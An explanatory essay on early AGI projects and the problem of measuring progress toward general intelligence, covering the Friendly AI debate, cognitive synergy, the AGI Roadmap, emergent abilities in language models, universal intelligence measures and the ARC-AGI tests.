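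Nobody tested the institute before it began, either. Yudkowsky admitted in 2008 that when he was young he had compared himself with others who said they would build AGI, and had become far too impressed with himself. By 2008 he wanted to work out the theory before writing code, which answers his own first complaint. But a project that waits to build until its theory is precise enough has no deadline, and its own members decide when the theory is ready.

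Their goal was "Friendly AI", a system whose aims would stay good for people however much it changed itself. One commenter in 2008 expected Yudkowsky to wait for a formal proof of safety before building anything. A proof would be a better milestone than a toddler with blocks because other mathematicians could check it. But the same commenter noted that the proof might be valid while the AI succeeded at the wrong thing, which is again the problem of construct validity. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky was more likely to convince himself that he had a proof than to find one.

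*Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* returned to the argument many years later. Its author had objected to the plan since 2004. The paper argues that a small team could never have been confident enough that it had found every hidden safety problem. The plan was therefore either pointless, because a careful team would never have launched the system, or reckless, because the team would have launched it anyway. Outsiders could not have settled the question by watching a trial run, because a mistake in a system that powerful might be impossible to undo.

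Steven Byrnes replied in the discussion that any other group building such a system, including a large international one, would face most of the same problems, so the plan should be compared with the alternatives. Participants also disagreed about what the plan had been. Some cited Yudkowsky's statements from 2001 onward about building Friendly AI. One, who had spent years around MIRI's researchers, remembered a plan to do technical research, build up a field and advise decision-makers. This disagreement makes it hard to judge whether the plan failed. MIRI later moved away from building such a system itself, mainly because the technical problem looked harder than it had hoped.

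### Why the plans stayed loose

Yudkowsky attributed the state of the field to the people it attracted. In the 1950s, able people such as McCarthy tried to build general intelligence because nobody knew how hard it was. By 2008, he argued, people of that ability understood the difficulty and worked on other things, so AGI attracted people who didn't understand it. This may be partly right, but it doesn't fit Legg well. He belonged to the same small circle and later co-founded one of the most successful AI laboratories in the world.

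Voss explained the same shortage differently. He roughly estimated that 80% of AI researchers didn't believe in general intelligence as a concept. Of the rest, 80% thought human-level AI was impossible or very distant, 80% of those left worked on narrow projects for commercial or academic reasons, and 80% of the remainder had poor theories. That leaves about one researcher in 625. He called the figures a caricature, and they are self-serving because they imply that almost nobody is qualified to criticize him. But he also described a real problem. An unfashionable subject gets little money or respect, so it attracts few people who could make it respectable.

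A shortage of money changed what Novamente and Voss's company built. Goertzel complained that funders wanted to see an impressive demonstration first, but he needed their money to build one. When funders asked an expert at the local university, the expert would probably tell them that human-level AI was centuries away.

But writing down a pass mark or a date for giving up costs nothing, so a lack of funding can't explain why those were missing. Isolation explains it somewhat better. The community set up its own society, journal and conference series, where people could take the goal for granted. This protected them from reviewers who rejected AGI out of hand, but it also left them with fewer skeptical readers to ask how anyone would know that a project had failed.

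Even sympathetic readers had no shared measure of progress. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* summarizes the answers of 21 people who attended the field's 2009 conference. Their median estimates gave AI a 10% chance of passing a Turing test by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. They agreed that superhuman AI would come last, but they agreed little on the order in which AI would pass a Turing test, do third-grade schoolwork and do Nobel-quality science. Without an agreed order, reviewers can't use these milestones to judge how far a project has come.

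When the same people were asked to imagine a huge increase in funding ($100 billion for most, $1 billion for some because of a typing error), their predictions moved by only a few years. Goertzel had said that $25 million could make the difference between slow progress and toddler-level AI in about five years. Twenty-one guesses don't prove him wrong, but most of his colleagues apparently didn't think money was the main obstacle.

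### Legg's proposal to fund several teams

In 2009 Legg thought the Singularity Institute was betting everything on one very constrained design, which seemed to him almost certain to fail. He proposed instead a parent organization that would act like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams and replacing any that failed to make progress with teams that had new ideas. Some people would study safety in the background. Once one team began to make serious progress, the focus would shift to making its design as safe as possible.

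Legg's proposal doesn't require agreement about which theory is right, and it makes it possible for each team to fail, but it does require a way to recognize progress. Suppose the parent organization had funded both Goertzel and Voss. After two years, one might have shown a game character that fetched objects and the other a program that explored mazes, and the funder would have needed to decide which was closer to general intelligence. A strict funder might also drop a sound design that had little to show until most of its parts worked together. A funder that was too lenient would go back to supporting everyone who sounded enthusiastic.

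Members of the community later tried to develop the measure of progress that the first projects lacked. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* sets out seven scenarios as milestones, drawing on ideas about how children develop. A shared set of tasks would have helped Legg's funder more than each team's own demonstrations, provided the teams accepted the tasks before seeing the results.

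### Counting the projects

Many more projects followed. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found 45 active ones. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found 72, including OpenCog and AGi3. They listed MIRI separately, as a group working on safety rather than on building AGI. The increase mostly reflects a wider search. When the researchers applied their new methods to 2017, they found that at least 70 projects had been active then.

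About three-quarters of the 72 projects had roughly 15 full-time staff or fewer, and some seemed to be one person's hobby. Only four had about 50 or more: DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain-simulation projects based in Switzerland. The survey left out most work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, unless the people doing it said they were trying to build AGI.

Fitzgerald and colleagues also give some support to Yudkowsky's remark about entry tests. They counted a project as active if it had posted any visible update in the past three years, even one that showed no progress, since research might be going on in private. They found another 39 projects that described themselves as working on AGI but showed little or no sign of it, and suggested that some were using the term to attract attention.

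The researchers sorted projects by their stated goals, and a project could have more than one. Benefiting humanity was a stated goal of 38 projects, advancing knowledge of 26, and profit of only three, although 45 were at for-profit companies. The researchers found no stated goal for 18 projects. A goal such as curing diseases with AGI describes a use for the system, but doesn't specify what the system will be able to do, or when. The surveys recorded seven attributes of each project, including its country, size and military connections, but not its milestones or deadlines, so they can't be used to count how many of the 72 were well specified.

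## Can partial progress toward general intelligence be tested?

Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, argued that a half-built general intelligence would probably do worse on any test than a much simpler program. For this reason, Goertzel thought weak early results shouldn't count against a project like OpenCog. If they are right, a funder who sees a poor demonstration after three years has learned very little from it.

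### Ten parts that need each other

Goertzel and Wigmore noted that researchers could name several plausible tests for a finished AGI, such as getting a university degree, but nobody could tell a system that was 25% of the way there from one that was 75% of the way. Whenever someone proposed an intermediate test, some researchers thought only a system well on its way to AGI could pass, while others expected a narrow program to pass too. The only way to find out was to have many people work hard on the test for a long time.

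Their explanation goes as follows:

1. With limited computing power, general intelligence needs several parts that work together, such as different kinds of memory that each learn in their own way. Goertzel and Wigmore call this *cognitive synergy*.
2. An incomplete set of parts does much worse than the number of parts would suggest. In their example, ten parts give human-level intelligence, eight give a badly impaired system, and six may give one that can hardly do anything.
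3. For any given task, someone can build a simpler system that does better than those six parts. A part that has to cooperate with nine others is harder to build than one that works alone.
4. A narrow program will therefore beat the unfinished general system on any intermediate test, and a low score doesn't show that the general design is wrong.

They stressed that they had proved nothing, and that no theorist really has a list of exactly ten parts.

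To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose each of the ten parts has a quality between 0% and 100%, and multiplying the ten gives the quality of the whole. Nobody has shown that the parts of a mind combine this way.

| Quality of each part | Quality of the whole |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a team has brought every part up to 80%, the whole system works at 11%. A narrow program that scores 40% would easily beat it, and would still beat it if the team raised every part to 90%.

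If the whole were the average of its parts instead of their product, ten parts at 80% would make a whole at 80% and the problem would disappear. But even when the parts multiply, the whole improves at every step. It gets about a hundred times better between the first and third rows, which a sensitive enough test would detect. A team that can score each part separately can also report the scores in the left-hand column. The calculation supports Goertzel and Wigmore's warning about tests with a high pass mark more than their doubt that anyone can measure progress at all.

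They also compared an incomplete AGI to two-thirds of a human brain, which they said may not be much use. The evidence from real brains is mixed. Tom Michael, a commenter who worked in neuropsychological assessment, wrote that planning needs many mental processes at once, so damage in any of several places can disrupt it. But surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy, and many of these children go on to talk and attend school. These cases show that losing a large part of the brain doesn't always destroy general intelligence. They don't refute the argument, because the removed half was usually working badly already and a young brain can reorganize itself.

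### Many tests, or a record of learning

Russell Wallace replied on an AGI mailing list that the difficulty came from the need for generality. A system can do very well on one test and fail at everything else, so he wanted a compound test made of many different tasks. Tim Tyler suggested having a machine generate the tasks, which he said Shane Legg was already doing.

Goertzel objected that the result would depend on how much each task counted. Suppose one system scores 90 on language and 20 on navigation, and another scores 40 and 70. Both average 55 if the tasks count equally, but if language counts double, the first averages 67 and the second 50. He also pointed out that a bundle of specialized programs would beat an early AGI on average, since each program would do well on its own task.

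Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, agreed with much of the argument but wanted to see each system's learning history. If someone claimed to have a robot that could make coffee in a stranger's house, he would be interested only if the same robot had built up to that skill by learning. Goertzel answered that a programmer could build in the finished skill and have the program reveal it a little at a time. This is a real problem if outsiders see only a series of demonstrations, but letting them choose what to teach the robot next would greatly reduce it.

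Goertzel thought a test might resist cheating if the organizers kept a wide variety of tasks secret and then watched each system learn them. He predicted that most AGI programs would do very badly on such a test until their parts began to work together, then improve in one large jump, which he called the "AGI Sputnik Moment", and progress steadily after that. This prediction makes his theory easier to test, but if it is right, a funder might see no progress for years.

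Another commenter, Josh Jordan, proposed using the Hutter Prize, which rewards programs that compress a body of text into a smaller file. Goertzel expected people to make small gains by adjusting existing compressors. He thought a humanlike mind could make enormous gains, but there might be no feasible progress between the two. Ten years later, this intermediate progress turned out to matter a great deal.

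### The Wright brothers' wind tunnel

In June 2012 a participant on an AGI mailing list compared the field's researchers to Don Quixote because they refused to put their ideas to any real test. He wrote that a proper technological field should insist on empirical testing.

Goertzel replied that tests of partial progress often make sense only to people who accept the theory behind them. The Wright brothers' wind-tunnel tests meant something to the brothers, but not to skeptics who doubted their understanding of aerodynamics. Similarly, OpenCog's team was working on a character that could reason about what to build while finding its way around. They considered this important progress, but people with other theories might not.

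The Wright brothers' wind tunnel is a good model for AGI research if private tests lead fairly soon to public ones. The brothers built the tunnel in Dayton, Ohio, in 1901, after a glider produced much less lift than they had calculated. A small metal wing in a box doesn't look much like progress toward flight, but they used the measurements to design the glider they flew in 1902. That glider flew well, and a skeptic could see this without accepting any theory.

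Another participant on the list suggested a modest way to do this. Each programmer would define a very simple test for their own program, and sympathetic colleagues would then change the objects or the problem slightly to see whether the program could still learn. Later they could try a different kind of input. This would require almost no resources, and it would show whether a program had only learned its author's demonstration.

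### Evidence that could still count against a project

Almost any project could use Goertzel and Wigmore's argument to dismiss poor test results. If a sound design and a hopeless one would both score badly after five years, a funder can't tell from a bad score which one they have, and the team can always say that it needs two more parts. Goertzel and Wigmore said they would celebrate if someone found a good measure, but they also advised AGI developers not to worry much about producing impressive intermediate results. That advice doesn't follow from their argument, because if one kind of evidence is uninformative, the team needs to look harder for another kind.

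Goertzel accepted that researchers working within one approach can measure their progress, as long as they trust the approach. Outsiders can use such measurements too, if the team says beforehand what it expects to find. In 2009, Laird, Wray and colleagues proposed ordinary experiments of this kind in *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems*. Researchers state how some feature of the system should affect its behavior, then vary the feature and measure what changes. For example, they can vary the amount of knowledge in the system, or add, remove or modify a part.

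Suppose a team has built a game character with a separate memory for past events. Before testing the character without this memory, the team predicts that it will still fetch a ball it can see but won't find a toy that someone hid yesterday. If the character finds the toy anyway, the team was wrong about what the memory does, and it can learn this even though the character is still far from human-level.

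Cognitive synergy also predicts that the same improvement helps more in a nearly complete system. In the ten-part illustration, raising one part from 80% to 100% adds 0.04 percentage points when the other nine are at 50%, but almost 13 points when they are at 95%. A team could check for this by adding the same part to a simple version of its system and to a fuller one. If the part helps about equally in both, there is little sign of synergy.

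These experiments can show that the parts depend on one another, but not that the whole is heading toward general intelligence. Removing a car's fuel pump stops the car, but this shows only that the car needs the pump. Laird and colleagues mention a measure that comes closer to generality: how much extra knowledge, training or re-engineering a system needs before it can do a new task. A design that is becoming more general should need less help each time. If programmers spend as many weeks preparing it for the tenth new game as for the first, it isn't becoming more general by this measure.

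Such comparisons are harder between teams. Laird and colleagues describe a US Air Force program that compared four designs on a few tasks in one subject area. One lesson was that it is hard to control for the knowledge programmers put into the systems beforehand.

### A roadmap with no agreed start

In October 2009, AGI researchers met at the University of Tennessee to work out shared milestones. According to the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, an account by participant J. Storrs Hall, the main difficulty was that nobody knew which pieces of intelligence were essential, or whether intelligence rested on a few powerful principles or "a huge kludge of random techniques".

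Twelve researchers published the resulting AGI Roadmap in 2012 as *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. They admitted that they had started without a well-defined starting point or an agreed target. They settled on Nilsson's goal as the target, which is a system that people can teach to do any of the thousands of jobs humans do. They chose human infancy as the starting point and drew a map with two axes. One axis follows the stages of a child's thinking described by the psychologist Jean Piaget, and the other follows Lev Vygotsky's ideas about how children learn from other people and from tools such as books. They placed their milestones on the map without drawing a route between them.

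The researchers took their requirements, with small changes, from Laird and Wray (2010), in *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI*. Eight characteristics describe the conditions of a proper test:

- The environment contains varied objects with complex structure.
- It changes and can produce things the system has never met.
- It has useful patterns on several time scales.
- Other agents affect how well the system does.
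- The tasks can be complex, diverse and new.
- The system can sense and affect the world only in limited ways.
- It has limited computing power.
- It keeps running for a long time.

Twelve further requirements describe the system's design. For example, it must take on new tasks without being reprogrammed, learn continually from experience, handle several kinds of knowledge, including knowledge about its own thinking, and vary how long it deliberates. Laird and Wray thought all twelve were probably necessary but didn't claim that together they were sufficient.

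The list of test conditions is more useful to an outsider than the list of design requirements, because anyone can see whether a test includes other agents or runs for a month. One design requirement is that the system must "realize a symbol system", which reflects a particular theory of intelligence. People who agree about everything a language model can do may still disagree about whether it meets this requirement. Laird and Wray also warned that a design that meets some of the requirements may be impossible to extend to the rest, so a team that has met nine of the twelve could be unable to meet the other three. Goertzel had a different worry, that such a team might be nearly finished while its system still looks useless.

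The Roadmap also lists 14 areas of competence, including perception, memory, planning, motivation and emotion. If a system did well on tasks from a quarter of these areas in several scenarios, the researchers thought its makers could claim interesting progress. At half, the makers could claim very substantial progress, and at 90% they could say they were almost there. The researchers didn't offer this as a rigorous measure, and it isn't one, because they hadn't fixed the tasks or the pass marks.

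Goertzel endorsed these percentages a year after arguing that a half-complete system might do almost nothing. The two positions are compatible because the Roadmap measures what a system can do, while his argument concerns how many of its parts are complete. But if he was right, a project could stay below the Roadmap's 25% mark for most of its development.

### Where the seven scenarios stand

The Roadmap announces seven scenarios but describes only six under their own headings. The seventh item on its map is Nilsson's goal, in the far corner.

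| Scenario | What the system must do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | Learn many games, including new ones, through the same picture, sound and controls | **Partly met.** Astra nearly solved the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games with OpenAI's harness, but did much worse with the organizers'. |
| Preschool | Act much like a young child among blocks, balls and people, as a robot or a virtual character | **No full trial known.** Language models can answer some of the questions in words, but robots still struggle in unfamiliar rooms. |
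| Reading | Work through the grade-school reading curriculum, starting with picture books, and pass the children's tests | **No full trial known**, though the text should be easy for current models. Details in pictures still cause mistakes. |
| Stories and scenes | Retell a story in another form, such as a film, and describe a film in words | **Partly met** for short pieces. Nobody has settled whether AI can follow a whole new movie as the Marcus–Brundage bet requires. |
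| High school | Join a real class as an on-screen student, learn from the textbook and get on with classmates | **No full trial known.** Models can do much of the schoolwork, which is only part of the test. |
| Coffee | Make coffee in a stranger's house | **Never run as written.** |
| Nilsson's goal | Learn any of the jobs that people do | **Partly met**, for some freelance work done on a computer. |

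The researchers insisted that every game player use the same interface, with no access to the game's internal state. By that standard, Astra's lower score is more relevant. The puzzle games are also visually much simpler than *Half-Life*, which the Roadmap puts near the top of its range.

The high school scenario includes measures that modern benchmarks mostly leave out. Testers would survey the other students about the system's social behavior and check whether its presence helped or hurt their learning. A model that gave perfect answers could still fail if it led the other students to stop doing their homework.

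Some of the preschool tasks are close to standard tests for children. In one, Sam sees Ben put a red ball in a red box. Sam leaves, Ben moves the ball to a blue box, and the system has to say where Sam will look for it. A language model may have read hundreds of versions of this story, so a right answer is weak evidence. The Roadmap anticipated a related problem, the "big switch statement", in which a simple program recognizes each task and passes it to a specialized one. It proposed using broad families of tasks and environments nobody had chosen in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool.

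AI has not acquired abilities in the order a child would. Language models learned to write essays long before any robot could clear up a stranger's blocks. The researchers chose not to put the areas of competence in a fixed order, because different designs tackled them in different orders, and that decision has held up well. Without a fixed order, we can infer little from success in one scenario about how far away the next one is.

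Members of the group kept looking for better measures. In *A cognitive API and its application to AGI intelligence assessment*, Goertzel and Yu (2014) proposed a standard set of queries covering the main aspects of humanlike intelligence. A system would score well by answering them while staying compact, so a large bundle of separate programs should score worse. Adams, the Roadmap's first author, proposed a test with many dimensions with Banavar and Campbell in *I-athlon* (2016), partly because Turing's test makes it hard to measure incremental progress. Both proposals suggest that people close to the 2011 argument didn't consider the problem hopeless.

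### Did language models gain abilities suddenly?

Language models have since provided much evidence about partial progress, because companies train many versions of different sizes. During training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. The loss fell smoothly and predictably as companies used larger models and more computing power.

Some individual skills seemed to behave differently. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that models did no better than chance at certain tasks, such as reasoning in several steps, until they reached a certain size, then did much better. They called these skills *emergent abilities*. The pattern resembles Goertzel's prediction of poor results followed by a jump.

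In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the scoring had produced many of the jumps. For example, a test might give a model credit for a ten-digit sum only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right 80% of the time, independently, it gets the whole answer right 11% of the time. At 90% per digit it gets 35%, and at 99% it gets 90%. These are the same figures as for the ten parts of a mind. The model's skill with digits improves gradually, but its score on complete answers stays low and then rises rapidly.

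A pass mark can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a hidden score that rises steadily with the logarithm of a model's size. If the score rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in size, four models might score 30, 40, 50 and 60. With a pass mark of 55, the first three would fail and the fourth would pass.

Schaeffer and colleagues found mostly smooth curves when they replotted results with continuous measures. They also made image-recognition systems appear to gain abilities suddenly by changing how the systems were scored. This is good evidence that scoring can produce an apparent jump in ability, but it doesn't show that scoring explains every reported jump.

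*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes the claim that jumps in ability "evaporate". One objection is to the test used to identify a jump, which divides the total gain across a series of models by the median gain from one model to the next and looks for a ratio above 100. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a total gain of 85 points and a median step of 10, so the ratio is only 8.5, even though most people would call the last step a jump. To exceed 100 with the same total gain, the median step would have to be below 0.85 points.

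Other researchers looked for jumps that remain when the scoring method changes. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that Du and colleagues compared models by their loss instead of their size, and found that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a threshold, even with continuous scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of small models' output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. This is evidence of a real internal reorganization, but it doesn't show that the ability to reason also appears suddenly.

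Which score to use also depends on its purpose. The strict score is right for deciding whether to rely on a model, because a bookkeeper can't use a ten-digit total with one wrong digit. A researcher who wants to know whether the next model will be reliable should count the correct digits instead.

### What language models did to the argument

Goertzel and Wigmore were right that a test can miss real progress. Anyone who judged small language models by whether they got hard arithmetic problems entirely right would have seen little reason to build larger ones.

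But the smooth fall in loss gave developers a measure of partial progress that didn't depend on any list of essential parts. It was close to the one Josh Jordan had suggested in 2011. Predicting text well and compressing it well are mathematically the same task, because a program can use short codes for whatever it predicts with high probability. Language models made most of their progress in the range between small improvements to compressors and a humanlike mind, where Goertzel had doubted that anyone could make meaningful progress. This progress didn't show up in the Hutter Prize results because the prize limits computing and counts the size of the program, which rules out large models.

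The evidence has also gone against the claim that a simpler program will win on any intermediate test. Specialized systems still lead in some fields, such as chess and predicting protein shapes. But in many others, including translation and answering questions about a text, general language models overtook programs built for the job, although they were still far from AGI by most definitions.

A defender could say that the argument was about systems assembled from separate parts, whereas developers train a language model as a single network. This is reasonable, and Goertzel and Wigmore did expect many routes to AGI. But it limits the argument to designs like OpenCog's, and a funder may then prefer a design whose progress is easier to see. A defender could also say that language models still lack some essential parts, such as lasting memory. In that case an incomplete set of parts can do a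 good deal of professional work, so a missing part must do less damage than the ten-part example suggests.

Falling loss means that a model is getting better at predicting text, but it doesn't measure general intelligence, so developers still have to test what the model can do. Wallace's varied tasks are useful for this, as long as the results include partial credit as well as passes.

Larkfield's invented plan from earlier, with its targets of 20, 50 and then 80 office jobs out of 100, shows why. Suppose each job takes twenty steps and one mistake spoils it. The system would need to get about 92% of steps right to complete 20 jobs, 97% for 50 and 99% for 80. A system that gets 80% of steps right would complete about one job in a hundred, and a funder who saw only that result might reasonably cancel the project. If Larkfield also published its step-by-step accuracy each year, the funder could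 see whether it was rising fast enough to reach 92% in time.

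## Can general intelligence be measured without using people as the standard?

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had already proposed one possible answer to Goertzel's worry about how to weight the tasks in a broad test. Their formula gives every possible task a weight without considering which tasks matter to people. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure that would work for a person, a fly, a robot or a chatbot. IQ scores don't meet that goal because they compare a person with other people. A collection of small programs for number series and shape puzzles could also get a respectable IQ score while being useless at everything else.

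### A score over all possible environments

Legg and Hutter started from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their setup, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. A more intelligent agent would also keep count of the results and change its guess if the coins turned out to be biased.

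To get an agent's *universal intelligence*, Legg and Hutter take its expected reward in each environment, multiply it by a weight, and add up the results:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), for every μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Υ(π) | The universal intelligence of agent π |
| π | The agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far |
| μ | An environment, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far |
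| E | The set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The *Kolmogorov complexity* of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the *reference machine* |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit of complexity |
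| Σ | The sum over all the environments |

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on this principle too. For example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

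Suppose there were only three environments, a coin game, a maze and a trading game, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. (Real ones would need much longer programs.) Their weights would be 0.25, 0.125 and 0.031. An agent that gets the full reward in the coin game and nothing in the others scores 0.25. It ranks above an agent that fails at the coin game but gets the full reward in both of the others, which scores 0.156, even though it has mastered fewer environments.

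IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov at chess, would therefore get a very low score. Describing chess takes a fairly long program, so chess has little weight, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic agent that only records which actions have led to reward after each observation. That agent would rank higher because it can use simple patterns in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter consider this the right result for a measure of *general* intelligence.

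### Why the choice of reference machine matters

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for drawing mazes can describe a maze in very few symbols. Suppose we switch to a reference machine on which the coin game takes 5 bits to describe, the maze 2 and the trading game 3.

| Environment | Which agent succeeds | Weight on first machine | Weight on second machine |
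|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | A | 0.25 (2 bits) | 0.031 (5 bits) |
| Maze | B | 0.125 (3 bits) | 0.25 (2 bits) |
| Trading game | B | 0.031 (5 bits) | 0.125 (3 bits) |
| **Score of agent A** | | **0.25** | **0.031** |
| **Score of agent B** | | **0.156** | **0.375** |

Agent B now scores twelve times as high as agent A, although neither agent has changed.

A theorem limits how much the choice of reference machine can change a complexity. Any reference machine can imitate any other if it has a suitable translation program, so switching machines changes a complexity by at most the length of that program. A difference of 100 bits hardly matters for an object with a complexity of a billion bits, but it can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

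Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as people chose a simple machine. Hutter was more pessimistic eight years later, when he and Leike called the measure "entirely subjective" in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score by definition, and found that an unlucky or malicious choice of machine can make it behave very badly. Their results show that the formula gives no way to settle a dispute between people who prefer different machines. The results don't show that two ordinary programming languages would give very different rankings, because Leike and Hutter picked their machines to produce bad behavior.

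*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the focus on decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection would remain even if everyone agreed on a machine. Preferring simple explanations is sensible when the evidence doesn't settle a question, but that doesn't mean success in a simple world should count for more than success in a complicated one. A hospital takes far more bits to describe than a coin game, yet most people would learn more about an agent's intelligence by watching it run the hospital.

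### Why nobody can calculate the score

Even with an agreed machine, nobody can work out an agent's exact score. Suppose a programmer finds a 40-bit program that describes the maze. To show that the maze's complexity is 40 bits, the programmer has to rule out every shorter program. Some of those will still be running after a year, and Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. The programmer therefore knows that the complexity is at most 40 bits, but usually can't prove that it isn't less. The agent would also have to be tested in infinitely many environments.

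Legg and Hutter accepted this because they were offering a definition, not a test. They used randomness as a comparison. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain list of statistical tests, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all. Legg and Hutter thought it better to define the concept cleanly and then look for better tests of it. This is the opposite of Bridgman's approach, in which the measuring procedure defines the concept. Their approach is reasonable for a theory of intelligence, but a company that promised to reach a universal intelligence of 0.4 would be setting a precise target that no outsider could check.

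### Two practical versions

Legg helped to build an approximate test a few years later. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call their score the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. It works as follows:

1. A generator writes random programs in BF, a tiny programming language with eight commands, to which the researchers added a ninth that produces random symbols. Each program serves as an environment.
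2. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so simple environments automatically get more weight and nobody has to calculate a complexity.
3. If a program needs more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action, the researchers discard it. This deals with programs that would run forever.
4. The agent plays each environment twice, once with the rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random averages zero.
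5. The agent's average reward over all the sampled programs is its AIQ.

The researchers tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs per test. In trials of 100,000 turns, the agents ranked in the expected order, from random action at the bottom to MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, at the top. But MC-AIXI learned slowly and lost its lead in shorter trials, so the ranking depended partly on trial length. Small changes to the language, such as the number of symbols, made little difference, but the researchers tried only one language. They also judged the test by whether the agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, which assumes that people can already recognize intelligence in simple programs.

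*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) describes an "anytime" test for any animal or machine, however fast or slow. The examiner can stop the test at any time and get a rough score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The test starts with simple environments and adjusts their complexity to the agent's performance. It leaves out environments that would reveal little, such as purely random ones and ones where a single mistake ends the game.

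Neither test has become standard for language models, and people have not always done well in artificial environments of this kind. Legg and Veness report that Insa-Cabrera, Dowe, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared people with a basic learning algorithm in small worlds of three to nine states, and the people did no better than the algorithm. Legg and Veness suspect that the worlds' simple random patterns suited algorithms better than people. That is plausible, and Legg and Hutter had already warned that the human brain is quite specialized. But someone who believes in neutral tests could equally conclude that people are less intelligent than we assumed. Most of us would reject the test instead, so we are still using people as the standard when we decide whether a neutral test works.

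### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that nobody can measure intelligence without specifying a range of tasks. For general AI, he chose the range of tasks humans can do, and he wanted to compare machines with people who start with similar knowledge.

Chollet also thought that researchers should stop treating skill as intelligence. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can produce great skill at almost any task in a system that can't do anything new. He defined intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency* over a range of tasks, which depends on three things:

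- **Priors**: what the system knows before it starts.
- **Experience**: how much practice or data it gets.
- **Generalization difficulty**: how different the task is from anything the system has already met.

In simplified form, a system's intelligence is the generalization difficulty of the tasks it masters, divided by the sum of its priors and experience. If two systems start with the same knowledge and learn the same unfamiliar game equally well, but one needs 20 rounds and the other needs 2,000, the first is more intelligent.

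Legg and Hutter had rejected efficiency as part of the definition of intelligence. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. This is a good objection to counting how much computing an agent uses, but Chollet's definition concerns knowledge and practice, and Legg and Hutter's own measure gives higher scores to agents that learn from less data.

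*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, raises a different objection. One speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. A retired judge who is slow to learn new card games may still give better advice about a family quarrel than anyone else in town, yet her decades of experience count against her under Chollet's definition.

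Chollet's formula is no easier to calculate than Legg and Hutter's, because he also defined its quantities in terms of the shortest possible programs. He therefore published a set of puzzles as a practical test, now called ARC-AGI-1. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation has since released two more versions.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of small colored grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair, and the test-taker has to apply that rule to a new grid and get every cell right. For example, the rule might be to find the largest shape and color it red. The puzzles need only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Vakde notes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that there are only about 1,000 puzzles, each with a different rule, so memorizing old answers helps little with new ones.

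| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Work out a rule from pairs of grids and apply it | The same, with harder rules | Play a turn-based game with no instructions or stated goal |
| Scoring | Share of answer grids that are completely right | The same | Levels completed, with less credit for taking more actions than people do |
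| Human baseline | Average of 64% on the public evaluation puzzles in one study | Average of about 60%; at least two people solved each puzzle | Median number of actions among people who completed each level |
| Early AI scores | About 20% in 2020 | Under 5% in early 2025 | 0.26% at launch |
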